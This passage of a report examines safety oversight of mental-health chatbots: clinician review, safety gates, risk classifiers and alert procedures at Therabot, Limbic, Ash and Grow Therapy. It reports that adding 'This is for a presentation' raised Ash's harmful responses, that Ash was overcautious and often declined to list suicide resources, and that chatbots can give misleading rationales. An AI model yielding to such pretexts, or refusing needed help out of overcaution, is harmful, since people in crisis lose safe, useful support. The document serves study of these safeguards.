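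Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for example after it had given medical advice. Participants sent roughly 27,000 messages. If Therabot replied once to each, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. The true error rate could be higher, since staff may have missed some errors and nobody has published a second review of the transcripts.

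The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with a team that was ready to step in. Its safety record depended on the team's 28 interventions. They probably don't account for most of the improvement in symptoms, although the trial can't separate their effect from the chatbot's. At the same rates, a service with 10,000 users would need about 1,400 safety interventions and 1,200 corrections over a similar period. If an operator cites the trial but employs nobody to do this work, it is selling a service that the trial didn't test.

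The researchers largely agree. Michael Heinz, the first author, told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health, and that a study team may have to intervene immediately. Jacobson told Depresh Mode that releasing Therabot "would not be judicious" without a larger trial, and that he wanted to compare it with human therapists. He expects oversight to shrink as evidence builds, with software choosing which messages a person should read.

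More than a year later, Valley News (2026) reported that Therabot was still available only in approved studies and that Heinz couldn't say when or whether it would reach the market. FindATrial's *Using a chatbot to help with anxiety and depression* lists a follow-up trial of a version for people with cannabis use disorder, with 15 planned participants and no control group. The trial can show whether such patients accept the chatbot, but it is much too small to show whether lighter supervision is safe.

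### A safety gate for counselling summaries

A written summary can be held until a clinician approves it. Yang and Ha (2026) give unusually detailed rules for this in *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*. They based their framework on a public Korean dataset of 1,661 counselling sessions and the AI models released with it.

Every summary or risk prediction starts as a draft. Before it can enter the record, it has to pass through a safety gate, a set of checks on whether:

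- the source supports each claim;
- the draft has left out or softened signs of suicide risk, violence, trauma or addiction;
- the wording implies a diagnosis that no clinician has made;
- private details have slipped in;
- any required section is missing.

A problem with any of these keeps the summary in draft until a clinician has dealt with it and recorded why. In a constructed example from Yang and Ha, a client talks about hopelessness, being unable to go on and being a burden to the family, but the summary mentions only anxiety and poor sleep, so the gate blocks it. The clinician returns to the source, adds a statement about risk and follows the local crisis procedure if the danger seems immediate. The record keeps the approved version, the flag, the reviewer's name, the time and the follow-up.

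The framework also limits how far an institution can go before it has local evidence:

| Level | Permitted use | Main conditions for entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Offline research | Permission to use the data; no output reaches clients or records |
| 1 | Internal pilot in which clinicians review every draft | Fixed model version, working safety gate, trained reviewers, audit log |
| 2 | Limited decision support that a clinician must confirm | Local data on missed cases, false alarms, workload and compliance with escalation rules |
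| 3 | Routine supervised use | Stable performance and acceptable workload during monitoring |
| 4 | Autonomous use | Not permitted on current evidence |

To see what clinician approval might catch, Yang and Ha ran automated rules over 139 summaries. The rules flagged 57 (41%) for unsupported content, 44 for overdiagnostic language and 76 for medicalised wording. Eight summaries lacked a keyword about self-harm or suicide that appeared in the original material. Twelve summaries raised no flags.

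No clinician checked which of these flags were real errors, and Yang and Ha warn against reading the figures as error rates. The rule for unsupported content flagged important clinical words that appeared in the summary but in neither the transcript nor a reference summary. It could therefore flag a good summary that described "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" as "suicidal thoughts". It could also miss a summary that changed "I'm not suicidal" to "the client is suicidal", because the word "suicidal" appears in the transcript. The summaries came from a small Korean model that is much weaker than those available in 2026.

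The figures do show a practical problem with the gate. If it stops nine drafts in ten, it hardly helps a clinician decide which ones need close reading, and people soon learn to dismiss a warning that nearly always appears. But if even a quarter of the flags for unsupported content were correct, about 14 in 139 summaries would contain invented material, and the framework's own rules would stop a Level 1 pilot in which that kept happening. Before relying on the gate, an institution would have to find out how often its flags are correct by having clinicians compare a sample of flagged and unflagged drafts with the transcripts.

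### Keeping the clinician's own judgement

A clinician can check a summary against its source before approving it, but a case formulation is harder to check because it is an interpretation. Two good clinicians may explain the same patient's panic attacks differently. *Clinical Reach into the Cognitive Space (CRITiCS)* addresses this kind of interpretive work, and its central idea is "reach", the extent to which a clinician can access and change the reasoning behind an AI output.

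The framework follows a case through five stages and assigns the software and the clinician a level of influence at each. Clinicians have little influence over the language model itself beyond helping to train or supervise it. They have somewhat more over the database that supplies the model with information, because they can help decide what goes into it. The software and the clinician both contribute to the formulation. The clinician should have high influence over planning and delivering treatment, and the software should have low influence.

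CRITiCS is most useful as a set of prompts for the clinician's own thinking. Much of the danger in mental health lies in "weak signals" (the framework's term), such as one sentence about a risk in a long clinical record. A clinician can ask the model where a claim came from and why something they expected is absent. A model or an inexperienced clinician may also make too much of a signal and read ordinary grief as severe depression. Under the framework, the software also checks the clinician, who may be biased or unable to keep twenty years of notes in mind.

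Nobody has tested whether clinicians who use CRITiCS make better decisions, and the paper leaves open how much reach is enough and how to measure it. Asking the model to explain its answer also has limits, because a language model can produce a convincing rationale that has little to do with how it reached that answer. It is safer for clinicians to write down a brief view of the patient's risk before opening the draft, so that any disagreement is visible and they have their own assessment to defend.

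### Attention and trust

The main objection to approving every output is that people are bad at it. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. They add that as a model improves, the reviewer's work changes from clinical judgement to waiting for an occasional mistake. Most of the paper's authors work for or advise Grow Therapy, whose product relies on an alternative to approving every output, but the objection also has independent support.

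Research on vigilance goes back to psychologist Norman Mackworth's 1948 paper, *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. Their detection rate dropped noticeably after the first half-hour. Reading a summary about one's own patient is far more engaging than watching a pointer, so the half-hour figure shouldn't be treated as a rule for clinicians. Mackworth's task is more like the work of a reviewer who spends all day reading strangers' conversations with a chatbot that is nearly always right.

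Shorter shifts won't fix automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor the same gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that usually announced important events. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events.

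Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when it was correct and about 46% when it was wrong.

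The closest experiment to having clinicians approve a chatbot's replies comes from primary care. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 doctors AI-drafted answers to patients' messages and planted errors in four of the drafts. Most of the doctors missed each error, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. This was a small simulation, and the doctors didn't know the patients. A treating clinician might notice that a draft didn't fit the patient. A similar experiment is needed with therapists reviewing mental-health drafts. The planted errors should preferably include omissions, because when a draft leaves out a suicide risk, there is nothing on the page to alert the reader.

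Operators can run a version of this experiment continuously. Airport security systems already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. A mental-health service could add test drafts with known errors to the review queue, record how many its clinicians catch, and intercept any they approve. It would then know how much protection the review provides, which it couldn't learn from a log of approvals.

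### How much labour full review would take

Full review at scale is more feasible than people often assume. Over ten months, users had 352,649 conversations with Grow Therapy's coaching tool. At five minutes each, clinicians would need about 29,400 hours to read them all. That would take roughly 20 full-time reviewers, each reading for 34 hours a week over the same period. The expense would be significant, but Grow Therapy has more than 25,000 clinicians in its network and could organise it.

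The five minutes are an assumption. Long or worrying conversations would take more time, and a reviewer who also had to write notes or call patients might manage half as many. But even 40 or 50 reviewers would be conceivable, so the hours alone don't rule out full review.

Delay is a bigger obstacle if clinicians have to approve replies before patients see them. The conversations came in at an average of 48 an hour, day and night. At five minutes each, that is four hours of reading every hour. Twenty reviewers on a rota covering nights and weekends would put about four on duty at a time, so all four would be busy every minute even if conversations arrived at regular intervals. Because arrivals would be uneven, a patient who wrote during a busy evening would have to wait before each reply. The operator would need many more staff in the evening and would pay some staff to sit idle overnight.

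Reviewers become less attentive as the system makes fewer errors. If each conversation contained ten replies and faulty replies were as rare as corrections in the Therabot trial, a reviewer reading 12 conversations an hour would see one faulty reply about every 17 hours. The drafts in Biro and colleagues' simulation were wrong far more often, and most of the doctors still missed the errors.

### The case for a clinician in every loop

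Supporters of full review can accept most of this evidence and still reject the conclusion. Reviewers missed many errors in the experiments, but they also catch some that would otherwise reach a patient. Human-on-the-loop oversight can leave an unflagged conversation with no human reader.

Another reason to require clinician approval is responsibility. Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years' experience who is not involved in Therabot, told Valley News that he has a fiduciary duty to act in his patient's best interests and that "the app doesn't really have that". A clinician who must approve an output has a professional reason to care whether it is right. The extent of that clinician's legal liability is a separate question, and holding them liable could be unfair if their employer allows only ten seconds to review each draft.

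Candido also questions whether constant availability is a benefit. He takes emergency calls but doesn't answer questions around the clock, because he thinks a tool that is always available can make people dependent on it. On this view, the wait for full review is partly therapeutic, and a service that can't review its conversations should hold fewer of them.

Vermont Legislature's *No. 156* (2026) similarly bars companies from offering mental-health services to the public, including through AI, unless a mental-health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. Professionals may still prescribe or recommend FDA-authorised software. They may also use AI tools if they review and approve any mental-health services the tools generate, according to PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI only therapy and tightens data broker rules*. Valley News describes the law as requiring a licensed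 professional to review AI-generated advice before it reaches a patient, which for a live chatbot would mean approving each reply.

The argument from responsibility is convincing for outputs that enter a record or change someone's treatment. A diagnosis, a risk rating or a new treatment plan can nearly always wait for a clinician, and each is important enough for a clinician to read carefully. The argument is weaker for live conversation. Someone who writes at two in the morning that she can't stop shaking may be better off getting an ordinary grounding exercise immediately than waiting until nine for an approved reply, provided the service can recognise when she needs more.

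An operator could have clinicians approve a set of exercises for each patient in advance. The chatbot could then guide the patient through them at any hour, while anything outside the set would wait for approval. Clinicians would read fewer drafts, and a larger share of those drafts would require a decision. The chatbot's conversations with patients would still need some form of live protection, because clinicians wouldn't be reading them as they happened.

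## Detecting danger during a conversation

When a chatbot answers within seconds, software has to make the first check for danger. The usual tool is a safety model, a separate classifier or language model that scans messages during the conversation. It can miss someone who is at risk or flag someone who isn't.

Two commercial products illustrate the main designs. Limbic, a London company, runs a series of checks on every message before its Unpacked service replies. Slingshot AI runs a safety model alongside its consumer app, Ash, while the chatbot continues to reply.

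### Checks before every reply

Unpacked provides cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) by telephone to people with depression or anxiety on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. An AI voice agent leads scheduled 20-minute sessions, and patients can also call to check in at any hour. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device* (2026) uses Limbic's published material to explain what happens each time a patient speaks:

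1. A risk detector checks the patient's words for suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others. If it finds either, the software passes the patient to a human and the LLM doesn't answer.
2. Otherwise, other models infer the patient's clinical state and choose the next therapeutic step from rules based on a CBT manual.
3. The software combines the message with this clinical context in a tightly constrained prompt, and a general-purpose LLM drafts a reply.
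4. More models check whether the draft is safe and clinically valid and whether the LLM followed its instructions. Only then does the patient hear it.

The supervising clinician also receives safety alerts in real time.

MIND-SAFE, the conceptual design by Boit and Patil, has a similar layout, but Unpacked is in use with patients. The main advantage of this layout is that the software can stop a dangerous reply before the patient hears it, but the patient has to wait for every check, and a false alarm interrupts the session. Checking the draft may also not compensate for a risk that the input detector missed. If a patient hints at suicide and the LLM responds with a pleasant question about sleep, the draft contains nothing harmful but doesn't address the danger.

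Limbic's published scores for these components are modest. The risk detector scored 0.69 on a set of 2,626 messages, and the check for unsafe replies scored 0.73 on 1,400. The measure is F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

A detector has an F1 score of 0.69 if it catches 95% of dangerous messages and 54% of its alerts are correct. It has the same score if it catches only 54% of dangerous messages and 95% of its alerts are correct. Many services would accept the first detector's false alarms, but the second would miss nearly half of the dangerous messages. Readers can't tell from the F1 score alone which one Limbic's detector resembles. Innolitics adds that the datasets appear to include examples Limbic used for tuning, which could make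 the scores higher than they would be on new messages.

### The Nature Medicine study

The strongest evidence for Limbic's system concerns the quality of its therapy. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a randomised study of 227 participants. Each had a live, unscripted session with a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary LLM or the same LLM inside what Limbic calls a "cognitive layer", its system of checks and clinical models. The LLMs were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Twenty-two clinicians, who did not know who or what had led each session, then rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, an established measure of therapists' competence.

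LLMs with the layer scored an average of 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the same models without it. About 74% of sessions with the layer scored above the 90th percentile of human-led sessions. The four LLMs varied in quality on their own but performed similarly with the layer. This is useful to an operator because a supplier can retire a model that a service depends on. Participants gave the AI agents and the human therapists similar ratings.

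The study provides little evidence about how well the risk detector works, because participants had concerns such as low mood or worry and none reported being at risk of harming themselves. Innolitics also points out that the ratings cover single sessions with volunteers and can't show whether patients get better.

Rollwage and colleagues looked for longer-term benefits in 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of Limbic's app in North America and the UK. About 52% of those with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. However, exposure was not randomly assigned. The layer is most active during structured exercises, so motivated users would encounter more of it and might have recovered anyway. The UK patients were also seeing human therapists. Limbic researchers led the study, which is another reason for an independent trial.

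### Unpacked's status with the FDA

Unpacked is on the US market without FDA authorisation. In August 2026, Limbic announced in a press release, republished by City AM, that the FDA had selected it for a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which is not the same as approval.

FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes a pilot for devices the agency has not authorised for the use in question. The FDA may choose not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while the manufacturer collects data on patients, but it still expects the manufacturer to apply for authorisation later. Applicants may submit data supporting a "reasonable expectation" that patients could benefit, which is a lower standard than showing that they do. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* also says the pilot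 is for devices the FDA has not yet cleared. Limbic advertises a UK Class IIa medical device certificate, which doesn't authorise Unpacked in the United States.

The FDA may waive requirements for a participant, including its rules on informed consent and institutional review boards. Limbic's press release doesn't mention whether the company asked for such a waiver.

TEMPO excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients, so Limbic has limited who can use Unpacked. According to Innolitics, the service is not for people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, or for frail people over 80. Limbic still needs the risk detector because someone without suicidal thoughts at admission may develop them later.

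### A safety model beside the conversation

Ash's developers published their safety design in the same paper as an audit of its live conversations, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*. Ash has two systems that work in parallel:

1. The conversational model reads the user's message and writes the reply. Slingshot trained it on de-identified psychotherapy data and experts' annotations, and it can recommend crisis resources such as 988, the US suicide and crisis line.
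2. Meanwhile, a separate safety classifier scans the user's messages. It starts with a quick model that uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to pick out anything that might indicate suicide or self-harm.
3. A slower language model checks what the quick model has picked out and dismisses false alarms.
4. If the slower model confirms the risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person. For up to five turns, the software also monitors Ash's replies more closely.

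The classifier doesn't have access to the chatbot's replies or internal state, so it can still raise an alarm if the chatbot has started to echo a user's hopelessness during a long conversation. The separation also lets Ash continue a useful conversation about a past suicide attempt while the banner appears. However, a harmful reply could reach the user before the classifier has finished.

Having a slower model recheck the messages that a quick model flags reduces false alarms, but the classifier can then miss a dangerous message at either stage. If the quick model caught 95% of dangerous messages and the slower one confirmed 90% of those, the classifier would catch about 86%.

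Suppose a user mentions that she has been saving up her tablets. If Unpacked's detector recognises the danger, the software passes her to a human, whereas if Ash's classifier recognises it, she gets a chatbot reply and a banner and has to decide whether to contact anyone. If either service's detector misses the message, that service depends on the LLM to detect the danger.

### The audit of 20,000 conversations

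The Ash audit reports in unusual detail how often this happens. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot, and the company supported the research of a fifth, Matteo Malgaroli of New York University. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. All came from users who had agreed to share their data for research, and these users may differ from others. An LLM judge assessed each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the judge flagged a conversation that the live classifier had missed, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement.

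In September, a conversation went to the psychologists if at least one of four runs flagged it. This produced more false alarms than they could keep reviewing, so in December the threshold was three of four runs.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of those, classifier also detected | 300 | 156 | 456 |
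| Remaining conversations for clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| No crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The higher threshold probably didn't hide many failures. In September, the judge flagged 318 conversations only once or twice, and none of them was a failure.

All three failures involved self-harm without confirmed suicidal thoughts. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but didn't provide a hotline. In the third, the chatbot calmed a user who wanted to cut herself but didn't give her any resources, although she had received them a week earlier. She later wrote that the urge had gone away.

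This last case shows a weakness in the measure. The audit counts the conversation as a failure even though the chatbot may have helped her, and it would count giving a hotline number as a success even if a desperate user ignored it.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800 conversations, but clinicians found no risk in 264 of the 800, so the chatbot had nothing to respond to in those. In 80 conversations, the classifier missed a confirmed risk and only the chatbot could help. It gave no resources in three of these 80 (3.75%).

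### How much the classifier missed

The classifier failed more often than the chatbot's good record suggests. Among the conversations the judge flagged, the classifier detected 456 and missed 80 that clinicians confirmed as dangerous. Clinicians didn't review the 456 detections. If all were correct, the classifier caught 456 of 536 dangerous conversations, or 85%, the highest possible figure for that set. If only half were correct, it caught 228 of 308, or 74%.

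Another part of the audit suggests the classifier's sensitivity could be lower still. Clinicians reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without seeing the judge's or classifier's decisions. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, or 1%. If the same share applied to the full sample, about 200 conversations would contain suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The classifier missed at least 80 of these, so it could have caught no more than 120, or 60%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only six cases, but it is a good reason to have clinicians check a sample of the classifier's detections too.

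The conversational model is therefore more than a backup, so its own reliability matters. Stamatis and colleagues tested it without the classifier on prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance use from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Ash gave harmful responses 6.2% of the time, while the rates for the six general-purpose models ranged from 17.2% to 52.0%. The general-purpose models ran without the safeguards that a company might add, so the test compares models rather than products.

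On the suicide and self-harm prompts alone, Ash's rate was only 0.4%, but it rose to 10% when the testers added "This is for a presentation," a simple excuse that shouldn't make that much difference. Nearly every model did almost perfectly on two other tests, which covered plainly unsafe requests and longer attempts to get around the rules, so those tests could no longer separate good models from weaker ones.

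Ash can also be too cautious. When testers asked 100 times for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly only 25 times, while the other models did so between 74 and 100 times. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's indirect answers could reflect sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance. Indiscriminate avoidance seems more likely here, because the person needs a list of resources.

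### The rule of three

Six of the 600 randomly sampled conversations contained risk, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues use the rule of three to estimate how many failures could remain among all conversations.

The rule of three applies when an event hasn't occurred in any of *n* independent cases. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. If the event doesn't occur in 600 conversations, the upper limit is 3/600, or 0.5%.

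A failure rate below 0.5% is less reassuring than it sounds because it is a share of all conversations, most of which contain no risk. In 10,000 conversations, about 100 would contain risk, and the 0.5% limit would allow 50 failures. Ash could therefore fail in half of the conversations that contain risk without exceeding the limit.

Sensitivity depends only on the six dangerous conversations. The LLM judge flagged all six and the chatbot responded to all six, but the 95% confidence interval for six out of six runs from 54% to 100%. Either could therefore miss nearly half of such conversations.

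A larger random sample would help. To show with 95% confidence that Ash fails in fewer than 5% of dangerous conversations, clinicians would need to review about 60 such conversations and see no failures. If 1% of conversations are dangerous, they would have to read around 6,000 to find that many. At five minutes each, the review would take 500 hours, which a company with a widely used product could afford.

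Stamatis and colleagues also estimate that the whole sample of 20,000 contained between 3 and 5.5 failures. They divided the three known failures by the judge's sensitivity, using 100% for the lower figure and 54% for the higher one. This assumes that the judge detects failed conversations as reliably as other dangerous ones. That may not be true, since a hint too obscure for the chatbot to detect could also be too obscure for the judge.

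### Why many alerts are false

Even a very specific detector's alarms are often false when danger is rare. In the random sample, the judge cleared 589 of the 594 conversations without risk, a specificity of 99.2%. Of the 11 conversations it flagged, only six contained risk, a positive predictive value of 55%.

The table applies the same specificity to 10,000 conversations and assumes that the detector catches every dangerous one:

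| | 1% contain risk | 0.1% contain risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations | 100 | 10 |
| True alerts | 100 | 10 |
| False alerts | 79 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 56% | 11% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. It raises about as many false alerts in each, but far fewer true ones among people at lower risk. A service that excludes people with suicidal thoughts, such as Unpacked, should therefore expect a smaller share of its alerts to be true than one that admits them. Staff at such a service may start to dismiss alerts, even though some are real.

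These figures are for a judge that assesses a whole conversation after it ends. A live detector that checks every message has many more chances to raise a false alarm. With 99.2% specificity per message and independent errors, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 15% of harmless conversations in which the user sent 20 messages. Errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the true share would probably be lower. Anyone comparing two detectors should still check whether their specificity is per message or per conversation.

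The right threshold depends partly on what an alert does. A banner requires almost no resources from the operator, so Ash can tolerate more false alarms than a service that hands each flagged patient to a clinician. But Slingshot warns in its instructions to its judge that an unnecessary alarm is distressing and can make users feel misunderstood. Operators also have to revisit their thresholds after release, as Grow Therapy has done.

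### Coded language and other languages

People often talk about suicide indirectly, and some invent their own codes for it. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for things like suicidal thoughts and self-harm scars. Colours showed the level of danger, with black for intense thoughts and red for being about to act. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier didn't flag the messages because they never mentioned suicide or self-harm. The conversational model recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

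Adding these symbols to a list of dangerous words would be pointless, since they mean nothing when anyone else uses them. A detector needs earlier messages to interpret them. Giving a safety model that context slows it down and requires it to process more private information. It could also make the model too quick to interpret ordinary sadness as danger in anyone who has once mentioned suicide. Slingshot's judge receives a user's history but is instructed to base its decision on the current conversation.

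Detection is largely untested for both products in languages other than English. MedTech Dive reports that Unpacked is limited to English speakers, which avoids the problem for Limbic but shuts out patients who already have trouble finding a therapist in their own language. Stamatis and colleagues don't break down their results by language, so a good overall score could hide poor performance for a small group, such as Spanish speakers.

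People express despair differently across languages and cultures, so translating a list of English warning phrases isn't enough. An operator that adds a language needs clinicians who speak it to label real conversations in that language. It also needs enough dangerous conversations to measure sensitivity, and 60 would be hard to find in a group that has only a few hundred conversations a month. Until it has enough, the operator could use a lower threshold for that group and accept more false alarms.

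Unpacked, a telephone service, presumably has to turn speech into text before its classifiers can check it. A transcription error could remove the one word that indicates danger, and this may happen more often with strong accents or poor phone lines. A transcript also loses pauses, crying and slurred speech, any of which would alert a human therapist.

### Talking about suicide and attempting it

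The Ash audit measured whether the software recognised talk of suicide or self-harm. It didn't track whether users later attempted suicide. "No missed cases" in the random sample therefore means that Ash responded in every conversation where clinicians found such talk. A user who planned suicide but talked only about work would not count as a missed case.

The miss rate also depends on how risk is defined. Slingshot told its judge not to flag most users who clearly deny that they would act and are engaging with therapy, even if they have passive thoughts of death. This is understandable, because many people in therapy sometimes wish they were dead and don't need a crisis response each time. But people who intend to attempt suicide may also deny it, especially if they fear that someone will intervene.

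Predicting suicide attempts is much harder than recognising talk of suicide, because attempts are far rarer. Suppose that ten of a service's 100,000 users will attempt suicide in the next week. A model that identified eight of them and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would flag about 5,000 people. Roughly one in 600 of those people would attempt suicide that week. Psychiatrists have tried to predict attempts for decades and can't do it reliably for individual patients either.

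Neither an alert nor its absence is good evidence of whether a person is safe or about to attempt suicide. An operator shouldn't advertise its detector as predicting suicide or use a low score as a reason to cancel a patient's appointment with a clinician. An alert can give someone a reason to ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts, and the user's answers will be more informative than the score.

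## Responding to an alert

An alert helps a patient only if somebody sees it in time and can act on it. Grow Therapy, whose AI coach supports clients between therapy sessions, is a useful example because the company has described its alert procedure to researchers, engineers, therapists and clients. The procedure is fast at first but slows down when a person has to take over.

### Grow Therapy's procedure

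Every message a client sends goes to two language models at once. One writes the coach's reply. The other is a safety model that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. As Scult and colleagues describe it, the response depends on how serious the concern seems:

1. At lower levels of concern, the conversation continues, but the coach checks whether the client is safe and offers relevant resources. If a client describes conflict with a partner, for example, the coach may ask whether she feels safe at home.
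2. At higher levels, such as active suicidal thoughts, the software pauses the conversation and shows crisis resources, including the 988 line. The client can't use the coach after that.
3. The treating clinician gets an alert in Grow's online portal and can read the messages that caused it.
4. The clinician decides whether to give the client access again.

Grow's own clinicians also check these alerts, according to *Building coach* by Smalley, a Grow engineer. They can restore a client's access themselves after a false alarm. False alarms will sometimes happen because Grow would rather frustrate a client occasionally than miss someone in danger. This arrangement may spare the client a long wait, but the coach could come back on before the treating clinician has looked at the alert.

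In the company white paper *Responsible AI in mental health*, Ramotar, Scult and colleagues (2026) write that "high-need situations are routed to human providers". According to Grow Therapy's help page for therapists, *Coach*, nobody reads the conversations in real time, and the alert is "visible in the provider dashboard". The page doesn't mention a phone call or text message to the clinician and sets no deadline for a response. In practice, clinicians will find the alert the next time they log in.

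### An alert at 2 a.m.

Suppose a client writes to the coach at 2 a.m. that she has decided to kill herself tonight. The safety model detects the danger, and within seconds the conversation stops and the crisis resources appear. The safeguards have worked so far, but her therapist is asleep and no one at Grow is watching, so no one else knows she is in danger.

A client in crisis at 2 a.m. can call or text 988, which is staffed overnight, or call 911. If she does neither, nothing else happens until her therapist opens the portal at nine. Grow Therapy's *Use coach in the iOS mobile app* warns clients that the coach is "not a crisis tool", and the company gives therapists a script for explaining that nobody monitors the messages in real time. But a client may have heard the warning months earlier and not remember it during a crisis.

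At nine, the therapist sees the alert. By default she can read the whole conversation, but if the client had switched on private mode, she can read only the flagged messages. She may also have another client waiting. Grow Therapy's *Clinical Risk Consultation Request*, a page of guidance for its therapists, describes an alert as "an opportunity to follow up with your client directly". The therapist might ask about suicidal thoughts with a standard questionnaire, such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, and update the client's safety plan. If the client doesn't answer the phone, she can try any emergency contact on file. If she still fears for the client's life, she can call a mobile crisis team or ask the emergency services for a welfare check, in which police or other responders visit the client.

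An alert could wait much longer than seven hours. One sent at 2 a.m. on Saturday could wait 55 hours if the therapist next logs in at 9 a.m. on Monday. For ordinary messages, Grow Therapy's *Grow Provider Standards* calls a reply within 24 hours an understandable expectation, and the company's *When to reach out to your provider versus the support team* suggests that clients contact support after 48 hours without one. A therapist who wants the company's advice about a risky case usually waits one or two business days, and the consultation service has closed from 23 December to 5 January. Grow tells therapists that this service isn't for emergencies and that they, as independent contractors, remain fully responsible for clinical decisions.

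A suicidal crisis can be much shorter than any of these response times. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 people after a suicide attempt. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between first thinking of suicide in that episode and making the attempt. Even a clinician on night duty would often be too late for them, so offering a crisis line immediately is essential. Other crises last for hours or days, and a call at 2.10 a.m. instead of 9 a.m. could prevent an attempt.

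Night cover might cost less than operators fear. If 2% of the coach's conversations led to a higher-level alert, Grow would get about 23 a day, or roughly one an hour. The 2% is close to the share that the LLM judge flagged in the random sample of Ash conversations. One clinician on duty could phone most of those clients soon after the alert, and keeping that post filled day and night takes about five full-time staff. But the true alert rate may be quite different, alerts would bunch in the evenings, and clinicians are licensed only in particular states. Grow could also pay a crisis centre to make the calls.

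### Showing a helpline and reaching a person

Most published tests stop when the helpline appears. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* describes a test of six general-purpose models using 180 prompts that simulated very high-risk disclosures. Four licensed clinicians developed the scoring framework, which covers five behaviours: acknowledging the risk, expressing concern, encouraging the person to seek help, naming specific resources and inviting the person to keep talking. The framework scores only the reply, so a model could show all five behaviours even if the person then closed the app and spoke to nobody.

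*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reports research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often don't refer users to help. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, Scale AI's DistressBench study. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the distress but offered no crisis resource in about 35% of test conversations. The headline misstates this as 35% of chatbots. The failure was most common in longer conversations, where the models kept offering sympathy instead. *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a review on an app maker's website, cites a test in which none of 29 purpose-built mental-health chatbots met a full crisis-response standard.

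Even if a service always shows the helpline, the person still has to read the number, decide to use it, get through and receive help. Nobody knows how many of the users who received crisis resources in the Ash audit went on to contact anyone.

Woebot, an older chatbot, shows how little an operator may learn about what happens to users after an alert. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that Woebot repeatedly reminded users that it was not a crisis service and that no human was reading their messages in real time. When it detected worrying language, it repeated this and directed them to human services. More than 1.5 million people used Woebot, and the company detected no serious adverse events. But at the general US suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 people a year, a group that size would have around 200 suicides. Many people probably used Woebot only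 briefly, so the number during use would be much lower, but it is unlikely to have been zero.

Operators could measure the later steps. The most useful figures would be the time from an alert to the patient's first conversation with a person, and the share of patients reached within an hour and within a day. Operators could also ask patients the next day whether they used the crisis line. Some observational evidence suggests that quick outreach after someone reports suicidal thoughts helps them start treatment, although people who answer the phone may also be more willing to accept care.

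### Services with staff and services with deadlines

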